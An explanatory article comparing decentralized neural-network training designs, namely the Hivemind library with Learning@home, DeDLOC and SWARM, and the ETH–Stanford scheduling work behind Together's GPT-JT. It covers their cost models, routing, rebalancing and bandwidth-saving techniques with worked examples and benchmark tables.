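# Hivemind and the ETH, Stanford and Together work on decentralized training

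## Two research groups and the problem they shared

Decentralized training means training one neural network on machines in different places that exchange data over ordinary internet links, rather than on a single cluster in a data center. Between 2020 and 2023, two research groups published designs for doing this with large models. One group, around Max Ryabinin of Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, wrote an open-source library named Hivemind and a series of related papers. The other, at ETH Zürich and Stanford, wrote a 2022 paper on how to divide the work among distant machines. Together, a young company, supplied the computing for that paper and later released its own model.

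Both groups started from the cost of training language models. In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) put the cost of training even a small GPT-style model, with 1.3 billion parameters, at $32,000, the price of renting 64 V100 graphics processors (GPUs) from Amazon for a week. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) valued the cluster used to train GPT-3 at over $250 million and pointed out that, for about the same money, a hundred thousand desktop PCs at $2,500 each have far more raw computing power.

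Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, was a precedent for using such PCs. It had more than 700,000 participants in April 2020. Each computer simulates a protein for a set number of frames and sends in the result, without needing data from other volunteers' machines. But machines that train one neural network constantly need each other's results, which makes the work harder to spread across volunteers' PCs.

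### Why training needs a fast, uniform network

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network's layers (the forward pass), measures the error, then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each parameter. It then nudges all the parameters and moves on to the next batch.

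Suppose four machines, A and B in Ohio and C and D in Frankfurt, train a model with 1.3 billion parameters in 24 layers. The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which every machine holds all 24 layers and computes a gradient from its quarter of the examples. The machines must then average their gradients so that their copies of the model stay identical. An operation that leaves every machine holding the average is called an All-Reduce. At two bytes per number, each gradient is 2.6 gigabytes, and in an efficient All-Reduce among four machines, each one sends about 3.9 gigabytes.

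The time this exchange takes depends mostly on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. The data-center servers that Yuan and colleagues used for comparison were connected at 25 gigabits per second (Gbps), enough to finish in little more than a second. The links between their eight regions on three continents carried 0.3 to 1.3 Gbps. At 0.3 Gbps, the GPUs sit idle for over a minute and a half on every step while the exchange finishes.

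Memory also limits data parallelism, because each machine must fit the entire model, its gradients and the optimizer's state. Ryabinin and Gusev assumed that a typical volunteer PC has a GPU with 2 to 12 gigabytes of memory.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by cutting the model into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers. Machine A holds layers 1 to 12 and C holds layers 13 to 24. A runs the examples through its layers and sends the intermediate outputs, called activations, to C. C finishes the forward pass, starts the backward pass and returns gradients to A. If A sent the whole batch at once, one machine would always be idle, so A splits it into micro-batches and can start on the second while C processes the first. B and D can run a second pipeline at the same time. A and B then hold identical copies of the first stage and average their gradients with each other, and C and D do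 the same for the second stage.

This combined layout produces two sorts of traffic, averaging and activations. The averaging happens once per step, and its volume depends on the size of the stage. The activations move constantly, in pieces of perhaps 8 megabytes for a 2,048-token passage, and their total volume grows with the batch. Latency, the delay before any data arrives, also slows them, and it reached 250 milliseconds on the longest links in the worldwide test by Yuan and colleagues. In the layout above, the activations cross the Atlantic and the averaging stays within each city. If A and C held the first stage instead, the averaging would cross the Atlantic and the activations would stay within each city.

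The slowness is also uneven, which makes it harder to tolerate, because an All-Reduce ends only when its slowest member is done. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues warned in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) that one participant with a poor connection can slow such a system by orders of magnitude. Pipelines are even more fragile. If one computer switches off, the computer before it has nowhere to send its activations, and in a conventional system everything stops. Ryabinin and Gusev expected 5 to 20 percent of volunteers' computers to fail at least once a day, so with thousands of participants, dropouts would be frequent.

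### The Hivemind library and the papers around it

People often use the name "Hivemind" for both the software and the research, which causes confusion. Hivemind is a library for PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for neural networks, and dates from April 2020. Its stated purpose is to train one large model on hundreds of computers belonging to universities, companies and volunteers. Its *Quick Start* describes it as "a set of building blocks".

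The other building blocks rest on a distributed hash table (DHT), in effect a dictionary stored across the participants' machines. A hash function turns each entry's key into a number, and the machines with the closest ID numbers store the entry. Each machine needs the addresses of only a few others. To find an entry, it requests the addresses of peers closer to the entry's number, and repeats this until it reaches a machine that stores the entry. With a million participants, the search takes on the order of twenty requests. A new machine can join using the address of any existing member. According to Hivemind's documentation, entries have an expiry time, so the record of a machine that has disappeared is eventually removed.

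Averaging is a separate component of Hivemind. The library wraps the optimizer that a PyTorch program already uses, and peers find each other through the DHT. In the tutorial, each peer takes optimizer steps on its own until the group has processed 10,000 examples. The peers then spend up to three seconds finding partners, average their parameters in the background, and abandon the round if it has not succeeded within ten seconds. A peer that joins late first downloads the model's current state from another peer.

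The library can also host parts of a model. A server holds some layers and runs them on request from other peers, and Hivemind's server module periodically re-announces those layers to the DHT. Forward and backward passes can complete even when some servers don't respond.

None of this is a complete training method. The papers specify who computes what, how often the peers average and with whom. DeDLOC, the 2021 method of Diskin and colleagues, is purely data-parallel and adapts the averaging to uneven connections; its experiments used Hivemind for that averaging. SWARM, which came later, sends micro-batches through pipelines that form on the fly. DeDLOC requires every machine to hold the whole model, but this is not a requirement of Hivemind itself, since neither SWARM nor the first system needed it. Development of the library also continued after these papers, and GitPedia's *Hivemind*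 lists a release from January 2026.

### Learning@home and its experts

That first system was Learning@home, which Ryabinin and Gusev described in a 2020 paper and which became the prototype for the Hivemind library. It assumed home connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) with 20 to 250 milliseconds of latency. Ryabinin and Gusev concluded that neither data nor pipeline parallelism would work over such connections, so they changed the design of the neural network instead.

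They built on the mixture-of-experts, a much older design in which a layer consists of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. For each input, a small gating function scores the experts, sends the input to the few with the highest scores, and takes a weighted average of their outputs. The model can be very large while each input uses only a small part of it. In the decentralized mixture-of-experts (DMoE), volunteers' machines host the experts, each machine taking as many as its hardware allows.

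With perhaps millions of experts on machines that come and go, a gate can't score each expert separately, and no participant can keep a full address book. Ryabinin and Gusev therefore gave every expert $f$ a position $(u_0, \ldots, u_{d-1})$ on a grid of $d$ dimensions. The gate produces one list of scores per dimension, and an expert's priority for input $x$ is the sum of the scores at its coordinates:

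$$g(x,f)=\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} g_i(x)[u_i]$$

On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, 2,000 scores are enough to rank a million experts. Many positions may be empty, so the search goes one coordinate at a time. It starts with the highest-scoring first coordinates, looks up in the DHT which second coordinates under them belong to live experts, keeps the best combinations, and continues until the addresses are complete. Finding the top four experts this way took about 0.3 seconds with 100 DHT nodes and 0.8 seconds with 10,000. That is slow for one input, but the time increases only modestly as nodes are added.

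Each participant runs a trainer, which sends batches through the layers, and a runtime, which hosts experts and runs their computations. A runtime updates an expert as soon as it receives gradients for it, so the experts need no All-Reduce. A trainer has many batches in progress at once, so the GPUs stay busy with the others when one is delayed. If an expert fails to reply, the trainer leaves it out and rescales the remaining experts' weights to add up to one.

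Not waiting leads to stale gradients, which are computed from parameters that have since changed. Sparseness helps because two inputs will often go to different experts, and updating one expert leaves the other unchanged.

These protections all depend on the mixture of experts, so Learning@home limited its users to one kind of architecture. An expert can have almost any internal structure; in one test each was a small Transformer layer, the standard component of language models. But the network as a whole has to consist of layers with many interchangeable experts. An ordinary GPT-style model has only one copy of each layer. If the machine holding the thirteenth layer disappears, there are no other experts whose outputs can be averaged. Every input also passes through that layer, so every update to it makes the other updates stale. Anyone who wanted to train such a model had to redesign it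 first or use another system. Hivemind's early project page still described its models as made of DMoE layers.

The experiments on Learning@home were encouraging but small. On four GPUs with artificial delays, it kept nearly its full speed as latency approached 200 milliseconds, while a conventional pipeline slowed down badly. Tests on rented machines on the two US coasts and in western Europe gave similar results. To check that the models still learned, Ryabinin and Gusev used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is easy for modern networks, and WikiText-2, a small body of text. On WikiText-2, the DMoE model did better when a tenth of the requests failed. They attributed this to the failures preventing the model from memorizing such a small dataset. That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the test was far from large-scale training.

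Learning@home's bandwidth requirement is also in some doubt. Ryabinin and Gusev report that the throughput tests used 100 to 200 Mbps, about what a good home connection offers. But *SWARM Parallelism*, in the version submitted to the ICLR 2022 conference, gives the requirement as at least 1 Gbps "even in toy experiments". Ryabinin is an author of both papers, and the figures are hard to reconcile. If the higher figure is right, most of the homes he and Gusev designed the system for could not have taken part.

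### The ETH–Stanford group and Together

Binhang Yuan, Yongjun He and Ce Zhang worked at ETH Zürich, and most of their co-authors, including Percy Liang, Tri Dao and Christopher Ré, were at Stanford. They used a standard GPT-style network, combined pipeline and data parallelism much as in the four-machine example, and ruled out any change that might affect the architecture or how the model learns. This left them with the scheduling problem of deciding which machine should do which piece of the work when every link has a different speed.

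The acknowledgments credit Together with the computation. Analytics India Magazine describes the company as a decentralized cloud for AI, founded in 2022. On November 29, 2022, Together's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) announced GPT-JT, a language model the company made by further training, over links of at most 1 Gbps, the open six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Researchers from ETH Zürich and Stanford were among the developers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-JT is an open-source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach*. A day later, Together's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) presented the scheduling paper as the company's own research.

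The two lines of research overlapped in time. *SWARM Parallelism* was under review for an April 2022 conference before the ETH–Stanford paper came out, but it was not published until the following year, at the machine-learning conference ICML (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023).

| Date | Work | Group |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Learning@home, Ryabinin and Gusev | Hivemind |
| June 2021 | DeDLOC, Diskin and colleagues | Hivemind |
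| Before April 2022 | SWARM, submission to ICLR 2022 | Hivemind |
| June 2022 | Scheduling paper, Yuan and colleagues | ETH–Stanford |
| November 2022 | GPT-JT, Together | Together, with ETH and Stanford researchers |
| July 2023 | SWARM at ICML, Ryabinin and colleagues | Hivemind |

### Two meanings of "decentralized"

The two groups used "decentralized" to mean different things. In the paper by Yuan and colleagues, it describes the machines. The scheduler starts from two complete tables, one listing the delay and the other the bandwidth between every pair of machines, and computes a single assignment for all of them. Together's post says that the problem calls for a global view. The paper also assumes that the links stay fairly stable and that every machine stays online.

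Hivemind also distributes coordination among the peers, with no master node to assign work. Each peer looks up what it needs in the DHT and works with the peers it finds. The group keeps working when some peers leave.

The difference is one of degree. DeDLOC needed at least one reliable "backbone" peer online at all times to admit newcomers, and its experiments relied on a list of approved participants and a dedicated service for the training data. It also computed a joint plan, but only for averaging, and recomputed it about twice a minute as people joined and left. A plan fixed in advance suits an organization that rents its machines or has firm agreements with their owners, because someone can measure every link and count on the machines to stay. Neither is possible with volunteers who close their laptops at night.

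## How each system assigns work to machines

Splitting a model into stages requires deciding which machines hold each stage and which of those machines process each micro-batch. Yuan and colleagues make both decisions before training starts and don't change them. In SWARM, the Hivemind group's pipeline system, machines can change stage during training, and every micro-batch can take a different route.

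### Putting a price on a layout

Yuan and colleagues divide a training step into tasklets. Tasklet $t_{i,j}$ is the forward and backward computation of stage $j$ on micro-batch $i$. With $D_{PP}$ stages and $D_{DP}$ parallel pipelines, there are $D_{PP} \times D_{DP}$ tasklets, one for each of the $N$ machines. In practice, each pipeline receives a stream of micro-batches per step, but the notation represents them as one.

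The scheduler's two tables give the delay $\alpha_{d,d'}$ and the bandwidth $\beta_{d,d'}$ between machines $d$ and $d'$. Where upload and download differ, the scheduler uses their average, because the same amount of data travels in each direction. It also uses $c_{DP}$, the size of one stage's gradients, and $c_{PP}$, the size of the activations that a machine passes to the next stage. The cost excludes computing time because the GPUs are assumed to be identical, so computation takes equally long in every layout.

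Averaging comes first. Let $C_j$ be a group of $D_{DP}$ machines that hold the same stage. Each machine in the group is responsible for averaging one portion of the gradients, of size $c_{DP}/D_{DP}$. It receives that portion from all the others, averages it, and sends the result back. The cost for the group is

$$\max_{d\in C_j}\ \sum_{d'\in C_j\setminus\{d\}}2\left(\alpha_{d,d'}+\frac{c_{DP}}{D_{DP}\,\beta_{d,d'}}\right)$$

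The sum adds up the time one machine spends on exchanges with every other member of its group, and the factor 2 covers the two rounds. The maximum is the time for the slowest machine. All groups average at the same time, so the slowest group determines how long averaging takes for the whole layout.

Then come the activations. If groups $C_j$ and $C_{j'}$ are neighbors in the pipeline, each machine in one needs a partner in the other. Such a complete pairing is a perfect matching, $M$, and the scheduler looks for the one whose slowest pair is as fast as possible:

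$$\min_{M}\ \max_{(d,d')\in M}2\left(\alpha_{d,d'}+\frac{c_{PP}}{\beta_{d,d'}}\right)$$

Here the factor 2 stands for activations going forward and gradients coming back. An algorithm can find this matching exactly in polynomial time.

Each pair of groups now has a communication time that applies if they are neighbors, but the groups still have no order. Choosing the order amounts to an "open-loop" travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities without returning to the start. A layout's total communication time is the averaging time plus the length of the shortest route.

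### Two GPUs in Virginia and two in Tokyo

A small example shows the tradeoff between these communication times. It has four GPUs, two in Virginia and two in Tokyo, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters split into two stages. Each stage has 1.3 gigabytes (GB) of gradients, and the activations total 0.1 GB. Links within a region carry 2 Gbps with 5 milliseconds of delay. Between the regions, Yuan and colleagues measured 0.524 Gbps and 143 milliseconds.

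Suppose both Virginia machines hold the first stage and both Tokyo machines hold the second. Each machine is responsible for half of its stage's gradients, 0.65 GB or 5.2 gigabits. Averaging stays inside a region and costs

$$2\left(0.005+\frac{5.2}{2}\right)=5.21\text{ seconds}$$

The activations, 0.8 gigabits, have to cross the Pacific:

$$2\left(0.143+\frac{0.8}{0.524}\right)=3.34\text{ seconds}$$

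The alternative is to give each region a complete pipeline. Activations then stay local and the averaging crosses the ocean.

| Layout | Averaging | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage inside one region | 5.21 s | 3.34 s | 8.55 s |
| Each pipeline inside one region | 20.13 s | 0.81 s | 20.94 s |

Keeping each averaging group inside a region is much faster, but only because the gradients are so much larger than the activations. When the activations reach 0.65 GB, the same size as the portion of gradients that each machine exchanges, both layouts take about 25.3 seconds. Above that size, the other layout is faster. Each 2,048-token passage produces 8 MB of activations, so 0.1 GB of activations corresponds to about a dozen passages per pipeline and 0.65 GB to about 80. A larger batch can therefore change which layout is best even if the network links stay the same.

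### Searching for a cheap layout

There are three ways to divide four machines into two pairs, and more than $10^{47}$ ways to divide 64 machines into eight groups of eight, although many of these are equivalent when machines share a city. Finding the best way to divide a network into equal groups is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves it efficiently in every case. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm to find a good layout, though not necessarily the best.

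The algorithm keeps a population of candidate groupings. It picks two at random as parents and combines them into an offspring, then improves the offspring with a local search that swaps machines between groups. If the result needs less communication time than the worst candidate, it replaces that candidate.

The local search needs a rule for choosing swaps. A standard one, the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, adds up the weights of all the links that a swap would affect. It worked poorly here, probably because a few slow links determine most of the cost of training. Yuan and colleagues replaced it with a rule that looks only at the fastest link inside each of two groups, $d_1$–$d_2$ in $C_j$ and $d'_1$–$d'_2$ in $C_{j'}$. Exchanging one end of the first link for one end of the second gives four possible swaps. The estimated gain from exchanging $d_1$ and $d'_1$ is

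$$\frac{1}{|C_{j'}|}\sum_{d''\in C_{j'}}w_{d_1,d''}-w_{d_1,d_2}+\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{d''\in C_j}w_{d'_1,d''}-w_{d'_1,d'_2}$$

where $w$ is the communication cost of a link and $|C_j|$ is the number of machines in the group. The first term is the average cost of the links from $d_1$ to the other group, roughly what $d_1$ would pay to send activations there before the swap. The second is the cost of its fast link to $d_2$, which would carry activations afterwards. The other two terms do the same for $d'_1$.

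For example, in a group with machines in Virginia, Ohio and Tokyo, the fastest link, between Virginia and Ohio, does little to speed up averaging, which has to wait for the slower links to Tokyo. If the Virginia machine moves to a neighboring group, that link can carry activations instead.

The rule ignores how the swap changes the averaging cost, which is reasonable only when a group also has slower links. In the example with four GPUs, each group has only one link, and applying the rule to the good layout would lead to a swap that more than doubles the cost. The full cost model guards against such swaps, because an offspring enters the population only if its cost is lower than an existing candidate's.

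To test the scheduler alone, Yuan and colleagues ran the same training system on 64 GPUs with and without it, setting the links to speeds they had measured between cities. For the runs without the scheduler, they averaged results over three random placements of the work. Training was up to 2.7 times faster with the scheduler, with the largest gain in the worldwide setting of eight cities. Random placement is a weak baseline, because an engineer who knew which machines shared a city could probably do better by hand. Kernighan–Lin is a stronger one. Both it and the new search rule beat random placement, and the new rule found clearly better layouts than Kernighan–Lin, but this comparison used the model's estimates rather than measured training times.

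### How SWARM routes a micro-batch

SWARM gives each stage a pool of machines instead of following such a plan. Like Learning@home, it has trainers, which take the micro-batches through the stages. A trainer needs no GPU, and one machine can run several trainers.

For each stage, a trainer looks up in the distributed hash table which machines currently serve it. It keeps two numbers for each machine: an estimate of the response time, and a running total of the processing time it has already assigned there. The next micro-batch goes to the machine with the smallest total, and the trainer adds that machine's estimated response time to the total. When the reply arrives after $\Delta t$ seconds, the trainer updates its estimate $e$:

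$$e \leftarrow \gamma\,\Delta t+(1-\gamma)\,e$$

The weight $\gamma$ was 0.1 in the main experiments, so a single slow reply moves the estimate by only a tenth of the difference.

Suppose machine A needs one second per micro-batch, machine B needs two, and each machine's total assigned time starts at zero. Of the first six micro-batches, A receives four and B receives two, which brings both totals to four seconds. The faster machine gets twice the work without anyone having to specify its speed beforehand. *SWARM Parallelism* calls this procedure "stochastic wiring", although the published pseudocode uses no random numbers. Routes vary because response times vary and each trainer chooses independently.

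If a machine fails or does not reply in time, the trainer sets that machine's total to infinity, effectively banning it, and sends the micro-batch to another machine in the same stage. The ban ends when the machine announces itself again in the hash table, which working machines do every few minutes. Machines also keep a queue of micro-batches, so a delay on one link does not immediately leave the GPU idle.

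Response times include the time data spends on the network, so a trainer in Virginia will get faster responses from a machine in Virginia than from an identical one in Tokyo, and will send the Virginia machine more work. Geography therefore influences the routes even though SWARM has no table of links.

### Moving machines between stages

Routing can spread work within a stage, but it can't help when a whole stage has too few machines, so SWARM also moves machines between stages. Every $T$ seconds, each machine writes the length of its queue to the hash table. The machines add up the queues for each stage and find the stages with the smallest and largest loads. The machine with the shortest queue in the least loaded stage then moves to the most loaded one, where it downloads the current parameters and optimizer state from the machines already there. New machines find their stage by the same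 procedure.

Only one machine moves at a time, so the rest can continue working. The bookkeeping grows with the number of stages times the number of machines in the largest stage, but it is negligible compared with training, even with thousands of machines. If one stage needs more computation than the others, its queues grow and more machines gradually move to it.

But SWARM's rebalancing, unlike the cost model of Yuan and colleagues, doesn't account for where machines are, because queue lengths contain no information about location. A stage's copies can therefore end up on both sides of the Pacific, which is the slow arrangement in the Virginia–Tokyo example. Trainers can favor nearby machines when they route activations, but the averaging has to include every copy of the stage, wherever it is.

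To test the rebalancing, Ryabinin and his co-authors recorded how many GPUs were online during 32 hours of a real training run on preemptible cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time. They replayed these arrivals and departures in ten simulations of a four-stage pipeline, removing machines from randomly chosen stages. *SWARM Parallelism* reports the resulting throughput as a percentage of that of an ideal strategy, which always keeps the stages perfectly balanced.

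| Rebalancing | Whole period | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 99.0% | 45.4% |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The overall averages understate the benefit of rebalancing, because without it the imbalance accumulated until the pipeline ran at less than half the ideal speed. A run lasting weeks would presumably fare worse without rebalancing than one lasting 32 hours. Rebalancing five times as often brought only a small further gain. When the simulations went from 4 stages to as many as 32, throughput fell with and without rebalancing, because at least one stage was more likely to lose an unusual number of machines.

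The machines in this simulation all had the same type of GPU. *SWARM Parallelism* also reports a separate measurement with mixed GPUs. A fleet of 400 T4 GPUs processed 8.8 samples per second, and 56 of the much faster A100s processed 8.0. Together they processed 13.4, about 80 percent of the sum. That is a good result for such a mixed fleet, but without a simpler routing rule for comparison, it is hard to tell how much stochastic wiring contributed.

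### What each design assumes

The two designs depend on very different conditions.

| | Yuan and colleagues | *SWARM Parallelism* |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Unequal, but stable and measured in advance | Unequal and variable |
| Machines | Always online | Join, leave and fail at any time |
| GPUs | Identical | Unequal in speed |
| Needed to keep going | Every machine | One machine per stage and one trainer |

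SWARM can keep training with only one live machine per stage because every machine in a stage has that stage's current parameters and optimizer state. If a machine leaves before the machines average their gradients, its accumulated gradients are lost, and the others process more examples to replace the lost ones until the batch reaches its intended size. If the last machine in a stage leaves, that part of the model is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere.

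*SWARM Parallelism* explains why Ryabinin and his co-authors did not use the global approach. They accept that global optimization can do much better than greedy routing when every machine's configuration is known. But in their setting, volunteers and preemptible machines can arrive at any point, and they considered it too difficult to keep rescheduling them centrally over slow, unreliable connections.

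This argument is reasonable, but it applies more to some decisions than to others. Changing which machines average together takes little time, and DeDLOC recomputed its averaging plan about twice a minute. But a machine that changes stage must download that stage's parameters. At 0.524 Gbps, the 1.3 GB from the example would take 20 seconds, not counting the optimizer's state. A scheduler that reassigned many machines after every departure could easily waste more time than it saved.

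Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to handle machines that join, leave and fail. They suggest saving the model periodically and restarting from the saved copy, though they expect that better solutions exist for decentralized training. For unequal GPUs, they propose cutting tasklets into smaller pieces and giving each GPU as many as suit its speed and memory. They think the search itself could also be improved, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Together also listed network jitter, meaning fluctuations in the links, as an unsolved problem. *HexiScale* (2024) later addressed unequal GPUs with a scheduler that allows asymmetric layouts. Its throughput on mixed GPUs was comparable to that of leading systems on identical ones.

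### Later tests of both approaches

*Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with its own router, GWTF. GWTF's machines negotiate routes with their neighbors, using a link cost taken from Yuan and colleagues, without exceeding the number of micro-batches each machine can hold in memory. The tests used five GPUs to simulate 18 machines arranged in six stages.

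With identical machines and no failures, the global plan took about 14 percent less time per micro-batch than GWTF, but computing the plan took much longer. SWARM did worst when machines had unequal memory and a 10 percent chance of crashing or rejoining in each iteration. On a Llama-like model, it then took 4.5 minutes per micro-batch, against 2.5 for GWTF, although SWARM's times varied enormously between repetitions. With equal memory and no crashes, the two took about the same time on that model. Blagoev and colleagues attribute SWARM's slowness partly to its greedy choice of the next machine, which ignores the rest of the route and the memory available. In a separate test of routing alone, GWTF found routes with up to 50 percent lower cost. However, that test used a stand-in for SWARM that chose the closest machine in the next stage, whereas SWARM's real rule also accounts for how much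 work each machine already has.

Accounts also differ on how SWARM handles crashes. Blagoev and colleagues say a failure during the backward pass forces SWARM to recompute the entire pipeline, and they tested it that way. *SWARM Parallelism* says a trainer can resend the gradients to another machine with the same weights. If that works as described, their comparison exaggerates SWARM's losses under churn.

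Machine placement and micro-batch routing can come from different systems. *SkipPipe* (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025) adapts the global method to assign machines to stages, then computes a separate path for each micro-batch. These paths deliberately skip some stages, which changes the training itself, so the reported speedups don't isolate the effect of routing. Still, in one setting, avoiding collisions between micro-batches on the same machine made training about 10 percent faster.

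*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of SWARM's approach, which trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Trainers sent each micro-batch through one machine per stage, favored faster machines and skipped failed ones. Pluralis, which built the system, credits SWARM as the foundation of its architecture. The run maintained its speed as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, far more churn than the 2022 scheduler could have handled. However, the system brought back one central component, a single service that admits new machines and assigns them to the stages that need them most.

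## How each system copes with slow links

Good placement keeps the heaviest traffic off the slowest links, but a lot of data still has to cross them. Yuan and colleagues assumed 0.3 to 1.3 Gbps between regions, and Together assumed up to 1 Gbps for GPT-JT, while the Hivemind group designed for slower links. *SWARM Parallelism* reports less than 200 Mbps for its main training run and 500 Mbps in each direction for its controlled tests. Household uploads are typically slower still, at around 60 Mbps according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, the 2.6-gigabyte gradient of a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes nearly six minutes to send once.

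A system can cope with a slow link in three ways: send data while the GPU is computing, compress the data, or synchronize less often. Yuan and colleagues relied on the first and on their scheduler's placement of the work, so their system computes exactly what a data center would. Compression and less frequent synchronization change the numbers the model learns from, so anyone who uses them has to show that the model still learns just as well.

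### Sending and computing at the same time

Yuan and colleagues divide each stage into three slots, one for receiving data, one for computing and one for sending the results. Each slot runs in its own CUDA stream, a queue of GPU operations that can run alongside other queues. If a machine needs two seconds to receive a micro-batch, one to compute it and two to send the results, doing these steps in turn takes five seconds per micro-batch. When the slots overlap, the machine receives the sixth micro-batch while it computes the fifth and sends the fourth, so it finishes one every two seconds.

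It can't take less than two seconds, though, because the link needs that long however fast the GPU is. Together described this work as hiding communication behind computation. On slow links, as the paper acknowledges, it is mostly the computation that is hidden behind the communication, so the link determines the total time.

Doing more computation for each byte sent helps further. A larger batch adds computation without increasing the averaging traffic, and putting more layers on each machine does so without increasing the activation traffic. Yuan and colleagues found that their system came closer to the speed of a data center in both cases.

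### DeDLOC and uneven connections

DeDLOC, the Hivemind group's data-parallel method, sends no activations, so slow links hold it up when machines average their gradients. Diskin and colleagues first made the machines average less often by using extremely large batches. Each machine accumulates gradients at its own pace, and the machines average them and update the model only once the whole group has reached the target batch size.

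DeDLOC also lets the machines start on the next batch while the averaging is still under way, so each update arrives one round late. Diskin and colleagues describe the system as mathematically equivalent to large-batch training on a cluster, but this is strictly true only if the machines wait for the averaging to finish. They cite earlier work in which the delay did little harm.

The more original part is how DeDLOC divides up the averaging. Suppose four machines have to average a 100-megabyte gradient. Three have 100 Mbps connections and one has 1 Gbps. In a standard All-Reduce, each machine averages a quarter of the gradient and sends 150 megabytes in total, which takes the slow machines 12 seconds. If the fast machine does all the averaging instead, each slow machine only has to send its gradient and receive the average. Sending and receiving overlap, so this takes about 8 seconds, and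 the fast machine's connection could handle its share of the traffic in 2.4 seconds.

DeDLOC finds such divisions by solving an optimization problem. Machine $i$ can process $s_i$ examples per second, and $c_i$ is 1 if it computes gradients and 0 if it only helps with averaging. $B$ is the target batch size and $P$ the number of parameters. The plan sets the rate $a_{ij}$ at which machine $i$ sends gradients to machine $j$ and the rate $g_{ji}$ at which $j$ returns averages to $i$. The aim is to complete as many updates per second as possible:

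$$\max_{a,g,c}\ \min\left(\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{B},\ \frac{\min_i\sum_j g_{ji}}{P}\right)$$

The first fraction is how often the group can compute a full batch, and the second is how often its slowest member can receive a full average. Computing and averaging overlap, so the smaller fraction determines the speed. The constraints are each machine's upload and download limits and the capacity of every link. Diskin and colleagues turn this into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

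The familiar arrangements are special cases. Identical, reliable machines use an ordinary All-Reduce, while a single machine with a very fast connection and little computing power becomes a parameter server, which collects everyone's gradients. In groups with plenty of GPUs, machines without one may spend all their bandwidth on averaging. Real volunteers' machines usually used a mixture of these arrangements.

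In most rounds, at least one of the several hundred volunteers had network trouble, so an average over the whole group would have failed more often than it succeeded. DeDLOC therefore averages in small groups, so that a machine that fails disrupts the round only for its own group. The members of each group change from round to round, which spreads the results between groups. For example, nine machines in a three-by-three grid can average along the rows and then along the columns, after which all nine hold the exact overall average.

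### The square-cube law

Pipelines have activations to send as well, and one might expect this to get worse as models grow. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin and his co-authors argued that it gets easier. Take a stage that multiplies an $n \times n$ matrix of inputs by an $n \times n$ matrix of parameters. The result has $n^2$ entries and each requires $n$ multiplications, so the computing time grows as $n^3$. The stage then sends $n^2$ numbers to the next one. The ratio is

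$$\frac{T_{\text{compute}}}{T_{\text{send}}}\propto\frac{n^3}{n^2}=n$$

Doubling $n$ multiplies the computation by eight but the traffic by only four, so the same GPU needs half the bandwidth to stay busy. Ryabinin and his co-authors call this the "square-cube law", after a principle in physics.

A Transformer behaves similarly. Suppose it processes $B$ sequences of $L$ tokens, with each token represented by $H$ numbers. Its layers need computation proportional to $BL^2H$ for attention and $BLH^2$ for the feedforward part, but send only $BLH$ numbers. The computation per number sent therefore grows with both sequence length $L$ and model width $H$.

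The SWARM paper measured how much of the time V100 GPUs were working when connected at 500 Mbps. The first three of the four models tested had 12 layers, one per GPU. The fourth, SWARM's own design, had three layers per GPU and sent compressed activations. Each model processed one 512-token sequence at a time.

| Round-trip latency | BERT-base size | Width 4,096 | GPT-3 width (12,288) | SWARM's own (width 4,096) |
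|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.0% | 32.1% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
| 100 ms | 2.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| 200 ms | 1.5% | 10.1% | 48.5% | 59.2% |

Tripling the width from 4,096 to 12,288 raised utilization about 2.6-fold, close to the threefold maximum the law predicts. Latency is a bigger problem than the paper's wording suggests. Large models did keep most of their efficiency at 100 milliseconds, as the paper says, but at 200 milliseconds even the GPT-3-sized layers left the GPUs idle more than half the time.

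The law also applies only to activations. A layer's parameters grow as $H^2$, about as fast as the computation for each token, so reducing the share of time spent averaging gradients requires large batches rather than wider layers. In a separate test with four GPT-3-sized layers on 16 machines, SWARM took 168 minutes to process a batch of 6,250 sequences and 7.4 minutes to average the gradients. With a batch of 250, the two steps would have taken about the same time.

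### Eight-bit numbers and shared layers

Few people train models as wide as GPT-3, so SWARM's main run used two further measures to reduce traffic. One was to send activations and gradients as 8-bit numbers, so that each value is one of 256 levels and takes one byte instead of two or four.

*SWARM Parallelism* also shares parameters between layers. Its model has three stages, each of which applies a single Transformer layer 16 times in a row. A machine therefore does 16 layers' worth of computation between transfers of activations, but stores and averages the parameters of only one layer. The whole model has 1.01 billion parameters and takes as much computation as an ordinary one with 13 billion, though that doesn't mean it is as capable as a model with 13 billion separate parameters.

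Ryabinin and his co-authors measured throughput with and without sharing, and compared it with an ideal case in which network communication takes no time.

| Machines | With shared layers | Ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 T4 GPUs | 17.6 of 19.2 samples per second (92%) | 8.8 of 19.3 (46%) |
| 56 A100 GPUs | 16.9 of 25.5 (66%) | 8.0 of 25.1 (32%) |

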